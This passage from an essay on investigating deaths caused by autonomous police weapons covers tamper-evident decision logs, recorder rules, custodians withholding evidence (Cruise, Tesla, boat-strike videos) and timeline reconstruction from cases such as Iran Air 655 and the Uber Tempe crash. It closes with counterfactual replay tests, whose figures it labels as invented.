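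In a chained log, the drone calculates the code for each entry from both the entry itself and the code before it:

hₙ = H(eₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the nth entry, H is the hash function, hₙ₋₁ is the previous code, and ‖ joins that code and the entry. If someone changes entry 400 from "phone" to "firearm", code 400 will no longer match the entry. Recalculating code 400 then creates a mismatch at entry 401, and so on to the end of the log.

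A chain isn't enough if the custodian has the whole log, because he can change entry 400 and recalculate all the later codes in less than a second. The drone can make this harder by signing each code with a secret key kept inside a protected chip. The custodian would then need the key to sign the recalculated codes, while investigators can check the signatures without it.

Somebody who seized the drone might still extract the key. In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey proposed that after each entry, the machine use a one-way calculation to turn its key into a new one, then erase the old one. Anyone who later steals the current key can forge new entries, but can't work backwards to the keys that protected earlier entries.

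The strongest protection is for the drone to send its latest code every second to a court or an independent police watchdog. Each code is only 32 bytes, so even a poor radio link could carry it. If the custodian later rewrote the log, its codes would not match the ones already sent. If he cut off the last ten seconds, the recipient would have ten codes with no matching log entries. The drone could also log a code for each raw image, so that investigators who recovered the images months later could check that they were the originals.

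Police forces and manufacturers would have little reason to object, because the codes don't reveal what the log contains. But for the same reason, the watchdog couldn't use them to reconstruct a log that had disappeared. It would need a copy of the log itself, perhaps encrypted, with a judge holding the key.

All these methods protect only what the software originally wrote. If a fault made the drone log a phone as a firearm, the chain would preserve the mistake. Anyone correcting the record later would have to add a new entry and leave the original visible, but the chain could not show whether the correction was honest. At Stockwell, it would have established exactly when the officer added the word "not", but not the officer's reason for adding it.

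### Rules for recorders

Airlines have had to carry flight recorders for decades, and the rules also cover protecting the record and handing it over. In the United States, newer airliners must record 88 types of measurement, including speed, altitude and the pilots' control movements, and keep the last 25 hours of data. The standard tests for recorders include an hour in a fire at 1,100°C and an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity. After an accident, the airline must preserve the recorders until the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, takes custody of them.

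Even this system sometimes loses evidence. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and it recorded over the emergency because nobody switched off its power in time. An autonomous weapon that continually replaces its oldest images could record over those of a killing if it stayed switched on afterwards.

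Aviation also has a way to handle sensitive recordings. In the United States, independent investigators hear the full cockpit recording, but the law forbids the safety board to publish the audio and lets it release only a transcript of the relevant parts. A similar arrangement might work for a weapon with secret sensors, if the investigators really were independent.

The European Union's AI Act has a much looser recording rule. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. It specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include when each use began and ended and which input data led to a match. Companies and users must keep the logs under their control for at least six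 months, subject to other laws. Unlike the aviation rules, the Act doesn't require anyone to store logs where they can survive an explosion, or to hand them to an independent investigator as soon as somebody dies.

The Act also doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which excludes most of the weapons being built now. A police weapon wouldn't fall under this exclusion just because it was a weapon, but Article 12 still might not apply to it. The Act's list of high-risk police uses includes tools for judging the reliability of evidence and the risk that somebody will commit a crime, but doesn't mention weapons. The biometric rules could bring the roadblock drone under Article 12 if it recognised faces, but if it only looked for guns, the Act might not require it to keep logs.

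The Geneva talks have come close to creating a recording duty but have not clearly done so. A July 2026 draft called for the weapons to be traceable and explainable. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Britain said that traceability meant being able to reconstruct the data and logic behind a system's outputs, and suggested keeping only the word "explainability". Dropping "traceability" could matter, because an engineer might be able to explain in general how a weapon works without any record of a particular attack. States still have time to add a clear recording duty. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, though Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they have not settled whether it will be binding.

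### What custodians have kept back

Regulators were misled about a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 without anyone destroying evidence. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The taxi had recorded all this, and Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began a series of meetings with officials. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had handled those meetings. The firm's January 2024 report found that employees had played the full video, or tried to, but that a poor internet connection had probably prevented officials from seeing it clearly in some meetings. The employees had not mentioned the dragging because they wanted the video to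 show it. The firm blamed bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees had intended to deceive them.

California's motor vehicle department learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the footage and received it on 13 October. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits eleven days later. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the federal road safety regulator. In November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

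The truth came out quickly because officials talked to each other and because California could take the company's cars off the road. The family of the man at the roadblock had no such power over the police. The case also shows that having a video doesn't guarantee knowing what it contains, since officials sat in a room with the evidence and could still have left with a seriously incomplete account.

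In April 2019, a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and badly hurt her boyfriend. In the resulting lawsuit, *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs' lawyers wanted the video and other data that the Tesla had recorded around the time of the crash, but the company said it did not have them.

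Tesla told them for years that it could not find this data. The lawyers' experts then examined a copy of the memory from the car's computer. They found that the car had sent the data to Tesla's servers within a few minutes of the crash, received confirmation that it had arrived, and marked its own copy for deletion. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that a hacker had helped recover the data. Tesla then found the data on its servers. Its lawyers said the company had made an honest mistake and hidden nothing. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment.

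The record came out because the plaintiffs had access to the car, and because a deleted file's contents often stay on the chip until new data overwrites them. An investigator at the roadblock should therefore take the drone before anybody restarts it, copy its memory, and order the manufacturer to preserve whatever the drone uploaded. She should also ask the company to keep the software version that was running that day, because an automatic update might replace it on every drone in the fleet before she realises she needs it.

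A record can be lost when its custodian is part of the state, as the deletion of British special forces' data shows. Military police were investigating allegations that special forces soldiers had killed unarmed people during night raids in Afghanistan. They had told staff at the special forces' headquarters to preserve the contents of a server there, but somebody at the headquarters deleted an unknown amount of data from it before the investigators could examine it. The public learned about this only years later, through journalists and an independent public inquiry that the government announced in December 2022.

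Soldiers, not autonomous weapons, carried out those raids, but a decision log on the same server would have been just as easy to delete as the ordinary computer data that was lost. Military police needed the cooperation of the organisation under suspicion, and they couldn't establish afterwards how much the missing files would have mattered. They wouldn't have needed to establish this if someone outside the organisation had held a copy of the server's contents.

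### Secret videos and secret software

Governments can also keep a record intact and refuse to show it to the public. On 2 September 2025, American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the US government said was carrying drugs. TRT World's *Secret US strike footage shows suspected drug boat survivors killed* describes the military's video, based on what two people familiar with it told Reuters. The first strike left two of the eleven people on board alive. They spent about an hour trying to turn over the wreckage before further strikes killed them.

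President Trump said he would have no problem releasing the video, then left the decision to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Hegseth refused to show it to the public but agreed to show it to congressional committees (Lawrence, 2025, *Group of lawmakers will be shown full video*). Lawmakers who had already seen it mostly divided by party, with Republicans seeing a legitimate strike and Democrats a possible war crime.

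The full video appears to remain secret. The New York Times sued for footage of several boat strikes, and its lawyers argued in July 2026 that the Defense Department had undermined its own case for secrecy by posting clips on social media (DeMuth, 2026, *NY Times Says Gov't Can't Justify Concealing Boat Strike Videos*). Later that month, the department told the judge that the full-length videos contained classified details (Berg, 2026, *DOD Says Boat Strike Videos Sought By NYT Are Classified*). Whoever holds the footage can control which parts of a killing people see by publishing clips and withholding the rest.

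A judge can sometimes examine secret material in private. In September 2026, a court ordered the government to hand over the secret legal opinion behind the strikes so that the judge could decide whether to release it, according to *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026) by the ACLU, an American civil liberties group that was one of the organisations suing for the opinion. The same procedure could work for a weapon's record, but families would need to know that the record existed and have the money and legal right to go to court.

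Civilian authorities also withhold recordings. For the 2023 article *How Police Have Undermined the Promise of Body Cameras*, Eric Umansky and his colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica counted 79 killings by American police in June 2022 that body cameras had captured. A year and a half later, the authorities had released footage of 33 of them, about 42%.

That figure measures what the public could see, and investigators may have had the footage in many of the other 46 cases. But when an officer's own force investigates him, outsiders may be able to check its work only if the footage is published. Christof Heyns (2015) wrote in *Use of information and communications technologies to secure the right to life* that recording devices on advanced weapons could improve oversight, but only with more transparency.

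A machine's software adds a further difficulty because it may belong to a company or count as a state secret. In September 2026, shortly before the Geneva group adopted its final report, Türkiye stated for the record that nobody should read the report as requiring "the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to a United Nations transcript.

Source code is the program as engineers write and read it, and training data is the examples from which the software learned to recognise objects. The statement doesn't mention investigations, and it would not stop a Turkish court from ordering a company to hand over either. Türkiye may mainly have wanted to protect its arms industry from foreign competitors, but an investigator from another country, or a family's lawyer, could expect the same objection.

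How much this would matter depends on what investigators want to do. To rerun the drone's decision, they need a working copy of the software but not its source code. The company could even let them run it on a sealed computer at its own offices. To find out why the software mistakes phones for guns, they are more likely to need the training data, which may have included too few pictures of people holding phones. But the term "proprietary technologies" is broad enough to cover the working copy too.

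### Which obstacles are peculiar to machines

Staff can delete a body-camera video as easily as a decision log, and a government can classify either. A force can tell a family that it has lost a recording, whether of an officer or from a drone. These risks are no reason to think that autonomous killings would be harder to investigate than human shootings, but buying drones is unlikely to make a state with a bad record of releasing body-camera footage more open.

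Some of the obstacles do come from the machine. Unlike an officer's memory, its record can be destroyed when the weapon explodes, take 12 hours to transmit or contain a company's trade secrets. The manufacturer also becomes a second custodian of the record, and it may fear lawsuits over its product. This could occasionally help investigators, because the company and the police force may blame each other and each might produce records to show that the other was at fault, but they might equally agree to say nothing.

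Losing the record also does more damage after an autonomous killing. Investigators can still ask an officer why he fired if his camera fails, but if the drone's log and images disappear, nobody can give a first-hand account of why it fired at that man.

Machines have one advantage over officers with body cameras, which is that engineers could build a weapon that can't fire unless its recorder is working and an outside body has received its latest code. Nobody would accept such a lock on an officer's pistol, because he might need it to save his own life. A drone doesn't need to defend its own life, though it might be protecting a person. A lock that needed a radio link would also stop the weapon from firing when somebody jammed the link, which is when armies most want autonomy. Police could accept that restriction more easily.

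Courts could give custodians another reason to keep the record safe. In *Salman v. Turkey* (2000), a case about a man who died in police custody, the European Court of Human Rights held that where only the authorities know what happened, the court can presume that they are responsible unless they provide a convincing explanation. A court could extend this reasoning to a state that deployed an autonomous weapon and then failed to produce the weapon's log. The family might then win their case without learning what happened at the roadblock.

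## Reconstructing what happened

Suppose the investigator at the roadblock is lucky and has the drone's decision log and raw images, video from a shop's security camera and a passer-by's phone, recordings of the police radio, and statements from four witnesses. She also has the man's body, the bullets and whatever was lying on the ground. Each covers only part of the event, and the time stamps differ by up to half a minute. Before she can ask why the drone fired, she has to work out what happened and in what order.

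### Building a timeline

An investigator can begin by choosing one reliable clock, such as one set by GPS, and measuring how far the others differ from it. She can compare two clocks using an event that both devices recorded. If the flash from a drone's gun appears at 14:02:50 in the drone's images and at 14:03:20 on a shop's camera, the camera's clock was 30 seconds ahead of the drone's.

If the shop's camera didn't record the flash, the investigator can compare its clock with an accurate one when she collects it, but she has to allow for drift. If the clock gains two seconds a day and is 36 seconds fast three days after the killing, it was 30 seconds fast when the man died.

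The investigator also has to correct for the time sound takes to travel. Sound covers about 340 metres a second, so a phone 170 metres away records the bang half a second after the shot. If she lined up the phone's video by the bang without correcting for the distance, she would place everything in the video half a second too early. A man who raised his hands just after the drone fired would seem to have raised them just before it fired.

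Physical evidence limits which timelines are possible, even though it has no time stamp. Three fresh cartridge cases from the drone's gun mean at least three shots, so a log that records only two is incomplete. A bullet's path through the body and into a wall can show roughly where the drone was, and whether the man was standing or already falling. Witnesses often misjudge how long something took, but they may remember the order of events and may have noticed things outside the cameras' view.

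The investigator should note the source of each timeline entry and how far off its time could be. She should also keep the original time stamps so that others can check her corrections. If three seconds of the log are missing, the timeline should show a three-second gap, even when the entries on either side make it easy to guess what happened.

### The shooting down of Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military jets also used. About seven minutes later the ship hit the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter and that it was descending and speeding up as it approached. The ship's computers recorded much of what led up to his decision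 to fire.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American military's investigation. In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, Fogarty (1988) combined data from the ship's magnetic tapes with statements, testimony and log entries from three American ships. He underlined the events in his timeline that came from the tapes, so a reader can tell them apart from what people remembered. He warned that he had to estimate some of the times, and that those events may be slightly out of order.

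The tapes were in excellent condition, and a Navy laboratory copied them with the loss of less than 1% of one non-critical tape. They showed the airliner climbing all the way. The ship's radar measured a steady climb to 13,500 feet, where the first missile hit. The airliner's transponder, a device that answers radio queries with an identifying code and an altitude, sent readings that rose steadily to 12,900 feet. The 600-foot difference hardly affects the dispute, which is over whether the aircraft was climbing or diving.

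Several of the crew remembered the airliner flying lower than the ship's data showed. One operator recalled it at 7,700 feet when it was 15 nautical miles away, but the data put it at 11,000. Another recalled 7,800 feet at 10 miles, where the data showed 12,950, and told the inquiry that he hadn't been able to get this out of his mind. A third remembered it descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots, when it was climbing through about 12,000 feet at 380 knots.

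Recordings of the ship's radio warnings support the tapes. Sailors on the Vincennes read out the aircraft's altitude as they challenged it, and their figures rose from 4,000 feet at 06:49 to 7,000 at 06:51 and 10,000 at 06:52. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, a minute or two after people on his ship had broadcast the correct altitude. Crew members on another American ship, USS Sides, also remembered the aircraft climbing, though there were no tapes from that ship to check their memories against.

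With the evidence in order, Fogarty found that the captain had received correct altitudes until about 06:53:45, when the airliner was some 15 miles away. The false reports of a descent came in roughly the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, mainly from an officer whose job was to pass information to the commanders. His own screen would have shown the altitude rising.

The inquiry had several explanations for the officer's mistake. After the hearings closed, Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment". The officer was already convinced that he was tracking an F-14, and under stress he may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. Fogarty also thought he might have misread his screen and swapped altitude for range, or called out only the range and been misheard by listeners who took the falling numbers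 for altitude.

The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet as it fell towards the sea, about 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. This may be a simpler explanation for the figure, as at least one crew member apparently remembered a real altitude but attached it to the wrong moment. An investigator with only the crew's statements could easily have taken their agreement on 7,800 feet as confirmation.

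The tapes could show that the crew was wrong about the altitude, but the psychological explanation of why the officer reported a descent remained an inference. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that the investigation had not satisfactorily reconciled the crew's belief with the data.

The tapes also did not capture every signal the crew could see, a gap that matters for any machine record. Several of the crew remembered seeing the aircraft transmit 1100 on a military transponder channel, a code they associated with Iranian F-14s. The main computer held only the airliner's civilian code, 6760, but the receiver could display signals that the computer never matched to an aircraft. Fogarty found that one operator had left his receiver pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner took off. In unusual atmospheric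 conditions, it could have picked up a reply from a military aircraft parked there, and the operator would then have linked a real signal to the wrong aircraft.

The biggest gap in the records concerned the people in charge. Investigators could reconstruct which buttons most operators pressed, and found that one had pressed the same button more than 20 times while waiting for a colleague to authorise a guidance beam for the missiles. But they couldn't do this for the captain, his main adviser on air defence or the officer directing the ship's weapons. The tapes show what data was available to the captain, but not how much of it he looked at. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

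The recording still made a large difference. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had at first told the public that the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour, and outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty contradicted him on all three points. An American officer ran the inquiry and the Navy had custody of the tapes, so outsiders had to trust both, although a finding is easier to trust when it contradicts the military's own story.

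The case supports both sides of the argument about autonomous weapons. It shows that a machine can record altitude much more accurately than a frightened crew can. It also shows that investigators can have such records when a human decides to fire, provided that the ship he fires from has computers that keep them.

### The self-driving car in Tempe

The death of Elaine Herzberg is closer to an autonomous killing because software was driving the car that hit her. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, she was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed her. The human operator at the wheel was supposed to take over in an emergency.

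The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) built its timeline mostly from data that Uber's system recorded. It asked the company to play back what the sensors had detected, and found that Uber's data on the car's speed and movements matched the data from Volvo's separate recorders. In the table below, "lidar" is a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and "other" is the software's label for an object it couldn't identify.

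| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | Predicted no path for her |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and other | Switched between the same two predictions |
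| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Placed her partly in the car's path and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Placed her fully in the car's path, found it too late to steer around her, and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
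| 0.02 | 39.0 | No new classification | The operator took hold of the wheel, which switched the system off |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected Herzberg in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it treated her as an object that had just appeared and failed to detect that she was walking steadily across the road. The designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

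The decision not to brake also came from the design. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, even though harder braking might have made the impact less severe.

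A human driver could hardly give this much detail about ten changes of mind in five seconds. The record let investigators separate the failure to recognise Herzberg from the decision to withhold the brakes. But because of a small communication delay, the NTSB couldn't tell whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before the operator took the wheel.

The crash record could not show what a different system would have done. Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its braking would have prevented a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product, so these figures are probably optimistic.

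Investigators could also check the operator's account. She told them that she had put her personal phone in her purse before driving, that her work phone was on the passenger seat, and that moments before the crash she had been using the car's tablet computer, which operators used to report problems with the automated system.

A camera in the cabin had filmed her taking a phone out of a backpack about 15 minutes before the drive and putting it at the bottom of the centre console. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards that spot. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes, and her final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five seconds. The tablet's data showed she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Her phone records showed she had been streaming a television programme.

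The camera couldn't record the phone once it was in the console, and the streaming records couldn't show where she was looking. Together they make her account very hard to believe, but they don't establish whether she lied or misremembered.

The car's video understated how well a driver could see the road. Street lamps lit it, and investigators who went there at the same time of night could see much better than the video suggested. The NTSB warned that the recording was unlikely to show exactly what the operator could have seen. Herzberg becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before the impact, which makes it seem that she stepped out of total darkness and that no driver could have avoided her. The car's radar had detected her more than three seconds before she appeared in the video.

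### The Patriot and the Tornado

British investigators had a poorer record of the weapon after an American Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait on 22 March 2003. The Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

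The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The investigators had the Tornado's accident data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. The US Army was running its own investigations and shared information with the British. The summary doesn't mention any recording from the Patriot's radar or computer, though one may have existed, and the Americans may have described its contents.

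The inquiry could still explain much of what happened. It established that the Tornado was at 17,938 feet and had just begun descending to land, and that its flight path matched the Patriot software's broad profile for anti-radiation missiles. The battery had also queried the Tornado's transponder and received no reply. The investigators thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

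The investigators found no firm evidence that the Tornado's transponder had answered any query during the mission. They were confident that the navigator had not switched it off, and thought a power failure was the most likely reason. The cockpit might not have warned the crew about such a failure. The summary gives no second-by-second account of how the battery classified the Tornado, so a reader can't tell how long the aircraft matched the missile profile or how close it came to falling outside it.

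The two governments also explained the mistake differently in public. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)*, an American military news report, attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's faulty transponder. The British minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The contributory factors in the British inquiry also included the Patriot's classification criteria, its rules for firing, and the crew's training, which taught them to react quickly and trust the system. A detailed record of the engagement might have shown how each factor affected the classification and the decision to fire, but it wouldn't have settled which deserved the most blame.

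### What a sensor registers and what was there

If the Tornado had vanished without trace, a log from the battery might have looked like the record of a successful defence. It would have shown an incoming missile, an unanswered query, a launch and a hit. Investigators knew the missile entry was wrong because an aircraft was missing, its wreckage was on the ground, and it carried its own recorder.

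Investigators can't correct this sort of mistake from a decision log, because it stores only the software's conclusion about the object. At Tempe, a log of classifications alone would have listed a vehicle, an unidentified object and a bicycle, without showing that a woman was walking across the road. Investigators knew that from video and from examining her body and the car, whose bumper had marks from both bicycle tyres.

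Objects that the software misses are harder to discover, because the log has no entry for them and looks the same as it would if nothing had been there. Herzberg had already walked about ten feet into the road when Uber's system first detected her. That takes around two seconds at an ordinary walking pace, and the system's list of detections for those seconds doesn't include her.

Suppose a child was standing behind the man at the roadblock and the drone's software missed her. In the decision log, the drone would appear to have had a clear shot. The raw images might show her, which is another reason to keep a replay record. But if she was behind a car or outside the camera's view, even a perfect replay would not show her. The investigator would need the shop's video, a bullet hole in the wall beside her, or someone who remembered that she was there.

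The same applies to the object in the man's hand. To find out what it was, the investigator has to search the ground around him, if possible before anyone moves anything. If she finds a phone, its records may show that he was on a call when he died. The person on the other end could then be a better witness than anyone at the roadblock.

### Disagreement about the same video

People who accept that a video is genuine and complete may still disagree about what it shows. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for a deputy who had ended a car chase in Georgia by ramming the fleeing driver's car, leaving him paralysed. The majority relied heavily on video from the police cars. They thought it showed the driver endangering other people so clearly that no reasonable jury could believe his version.

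Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and Donald Braman tested this in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009) by showing the video to 1,350 Americans. Most sided with the Court, and roughly three-quarters thought that the risk to the public justified deadly force. But black viewers, people on low incomes, and liberals were more likely to side with the driver. Viewers disagreed mainly about how dangerous his driving was and whether the police could have let him go, not about when the deputy hit his car. So the experiment gives little reason to distrust a timeline taken from video, but good reason to doubt that the timeline will settle whether a killing was justified.

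The position of the camera can also affect how viewers judge intent. Broderick Turner and colleagues (2019), in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage*, ran eight experiments with 2,119 participants. People who watched an incident through an officer's body camera judged his actions to be less intentional than people who watched the same incident from a dashboard camera, partly because a body camera shows little of the person wearing it.

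A drone's camera doesn't show the drone either. Viewers at an inquest might watch the whole killing from the weapon's position, with the man at the centre of the picture and the people who sent the drone out of sight. The experiments involved human officers, so we can't infer from them whether drone footage would have this effect, or how large it would be. But showing the jury the shop's video alongside the drone's would be an easy precaution.

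### When outside evidence is still needed

An investigator can rely on the machine record alone for a few narrow facts, such as when the drone fired, if its clock was right and nobody has changed the log. She needs outside evidence for almost anything the drone could have misclassified or missed, and for events before it arrived. For example, a witness might have heard an officer order the man to take something out of his pocket, which would change the meaning of the drone's images even if every entry in its log was accurate.

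The outside evidence should come from a source that doesn't share the drone's weaknesses. A second drone with the same software may share them, and a police report adds no independent evidence if the officer wrote it after reading the log. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the officer who reported that the airliner was descending, but Crowe noted that they might not have concluded this independently. One operator reported hearing that the aircraft had dropped by 5,000 to 6,000 feet, although his own console didn't display altitude.

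Investigators have to collect the ordinary evidence at once, even when they expect an excellent log. The police may take weeks to hand over the drone's data, and by then rain may have washed away the blood, a nearby shop may have recorded over its video, and witnesses may have read in the news that the dead man had a gun.

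## Finding out why the machine fired

The investigator has found a phone, but no gun, where the man at the roadblock fell. The drone's log shows that its software scored the object in his hand as a firearm at 0.91, and that the police had set the drone to fire at 0.90 or above. This gives her one explanation for why it fired, which is that the score passed the threshold.

This explanation probably won't satisfy the man's family. They may want to know what about the phone, his hand or the light produced such a high score, which the investigator can explore by rerunning the software on altered images. They may also want to know why anybody built a police weapon that fires at a score of 0.90. To find out, she needs to read test reports, contracts and emails, and talk to the people who wrote them.

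These answers are easy to confuse. If a police spokesman says that the drone fired because it detected a firearm with high confidence, that sounds like a justification, but he has only restated the rule that the drone fires above a certain confidence threshold. At Tempe, the car's data showed that Uber's software had held back the brakes, but investigators had to learn the reason from the company.

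### Running the decision again

Investigators can't recreate the exact scene at the roadblock and erase the officer's memory of the shooting to see whether he would fire again. The nearest substitute is a simulator. In a 2007 study by the psychologist Joshua Correll and colleagues, Denver police officers playing a video game were quicker to "shoot" armed black men than armed white men, although their decisions about whom to shoot were less biased than those of members of the public. Such results show how officers tend to behave, but they can't establish why a particular officer fired.

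An investigator can run the software on the same scene as often as she likes. She can replay the stored data unchanged, or run a counterfactual test, in which she changes one thing and sees whether the outcome changes. Both methods depend on four conditions.

- The drone must have stored everything its software used. This includes the images from before the shot, because software that follows a moving object carries information from one image to the next. If the drone averaged its scores over ten images, the last image alone won't reproduce the 0.91.
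- The investigator needs the exact software version and settings that were running at the time. The manufacturer may have corrected the fault since then, and could hand over the corrected version by mistake or on purpose.
- The software must not have changed itself in the field. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes autonomous weapons whose software goes on learning from live data. After such a weapon killed somebody, the version that fired might exist only until the next adjustment. Police could refuse to buy weapons that work this way, or require the drone to save a copy of itself before each change.
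- The same calculation must give the same result each time, which computers don't guarantee.

The last condition can fail because computers round numbers. In the 32-bit arithmetic that image software often uses, 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the final digit. If the computer then subtracts 100,000,000, it gets 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics chips split a long sum among many small processors, which may finish in a different order on each run. The effect on a score is usually tiny, but it can matter when the score is 0.9000001 and the threshold is 0.90. Engineers can force the chip to add in a fixed order, but this slows the calculation.

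The investigator should start with an unaltered replay. If it reproduces the recorded 0.91, she has good evidence that her copy of the decision is complete. If it gives 0.74, something is missing or somebody has changed something, and she shouldn't rely on further tests until she knows which.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the unaltered replay gives 0.91 every time. Repeating it can't show how close the decision was, so the investigator adds a little random noise to the image on which the drone fired, about as much as the difference between two photographs of the same scene from the same camera. She makes 1,000 noisy versions and counts how many lead the drone to fire. She then repeats the test on two edited images, one in which the man's hand is empty and one in which his skin is darker.

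If the machine fires in a share *p* of *n* reruns, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 620 firings in 1,000 reruns, this is √(0.62 × 0.38/1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is roughly twice that, or about 3 points.

| Version of the image | Times fired in 1,000 | Share | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man as he was, holding a phone | 620 | 62.0% | ±3.0 |
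| Hand empty | 15 | 1.5% | ±0.8 |
| Darker skin, holding a phone | 710 | 71.0% | ±2.8 |

The 620 high scores show that the decision was fragile, since slightly different camera noise would have kept the score below the threshold 38% of the time. The man was holding a phone, so the drone was wrong all 620 times, and the figure doesn't mean it was 62% likely to be right. The drone also checks 30 images a second and needs only one high score, so the man's chance of surviving wasn't simply 38%. If each image were a separate chance with the same odds, he would have had about a 5% chance (0.38³) of getting through three images, or a tenth of a second. To estimate his real chances, she would have to rerun the whole encounter.

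Emptying the man's hand cuts the firings by 60.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. This is far too large to be noise, so most of the firings depended on what was in his hand. But the test doesn't show that the phone's shape was responsible, because removing the phone also changes the position of his fingers and takes away a dark rectangle with a bright edge. She could find out more by trying a wallet, a bottle or a phone of another colour. The remaining 15 firings are disturbing because the man was holding nothing in those versions.

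The gap for darker skin is 9 points. To get its standard error, she combines the errors of the two shares:

√(0.0153² + 0.0144²) ≈ 0.021

This gives a margin of error of about 4.1 points, so the true gap probably lies between 5 and 13. If the edit made no difference, noise would produce a gap this large only about once in 50,000 tests. She can be confident that the edit raised the risk in this scene.

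She can't conclude that the man died because of his skin colour, since the drone usually fired at the unedited image as well. The result suggests that a darker-skinned man in his place would have been in greater danger. That might be because a dark phone stands out less against a dark hand, which she could check by putting a dark glove on the lighter-skinned man in the image. To learn how the drone behaves elsewhere, she would need to repeat the test on several hundred recorded scenes with different people, streets and weather.

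More reruns wouldn't help with this, because they would all show the same man in the same light. Doing 100,000 of them would only shrink the margins of error to a tenth of their size.

She can get a more precise answer by using the same 1,000 noise patterns for both versions and comparing the results in pairs. Suppose 610 patterns made the drone fire at both men, 100 made it fire only at the darker-skinned man and 10 only at the lighter-skinned one. The gap is still 9 points, but the margin falls to about 2. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used paired tests of this kind to look for biases in language models that screened job applicants, loan requests and university applications. They also corrected for the number of biases they tested. An investigator should do the same, because if she tries 20 edits that make no real difference, on average one will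 look significant at the usual 5% level.

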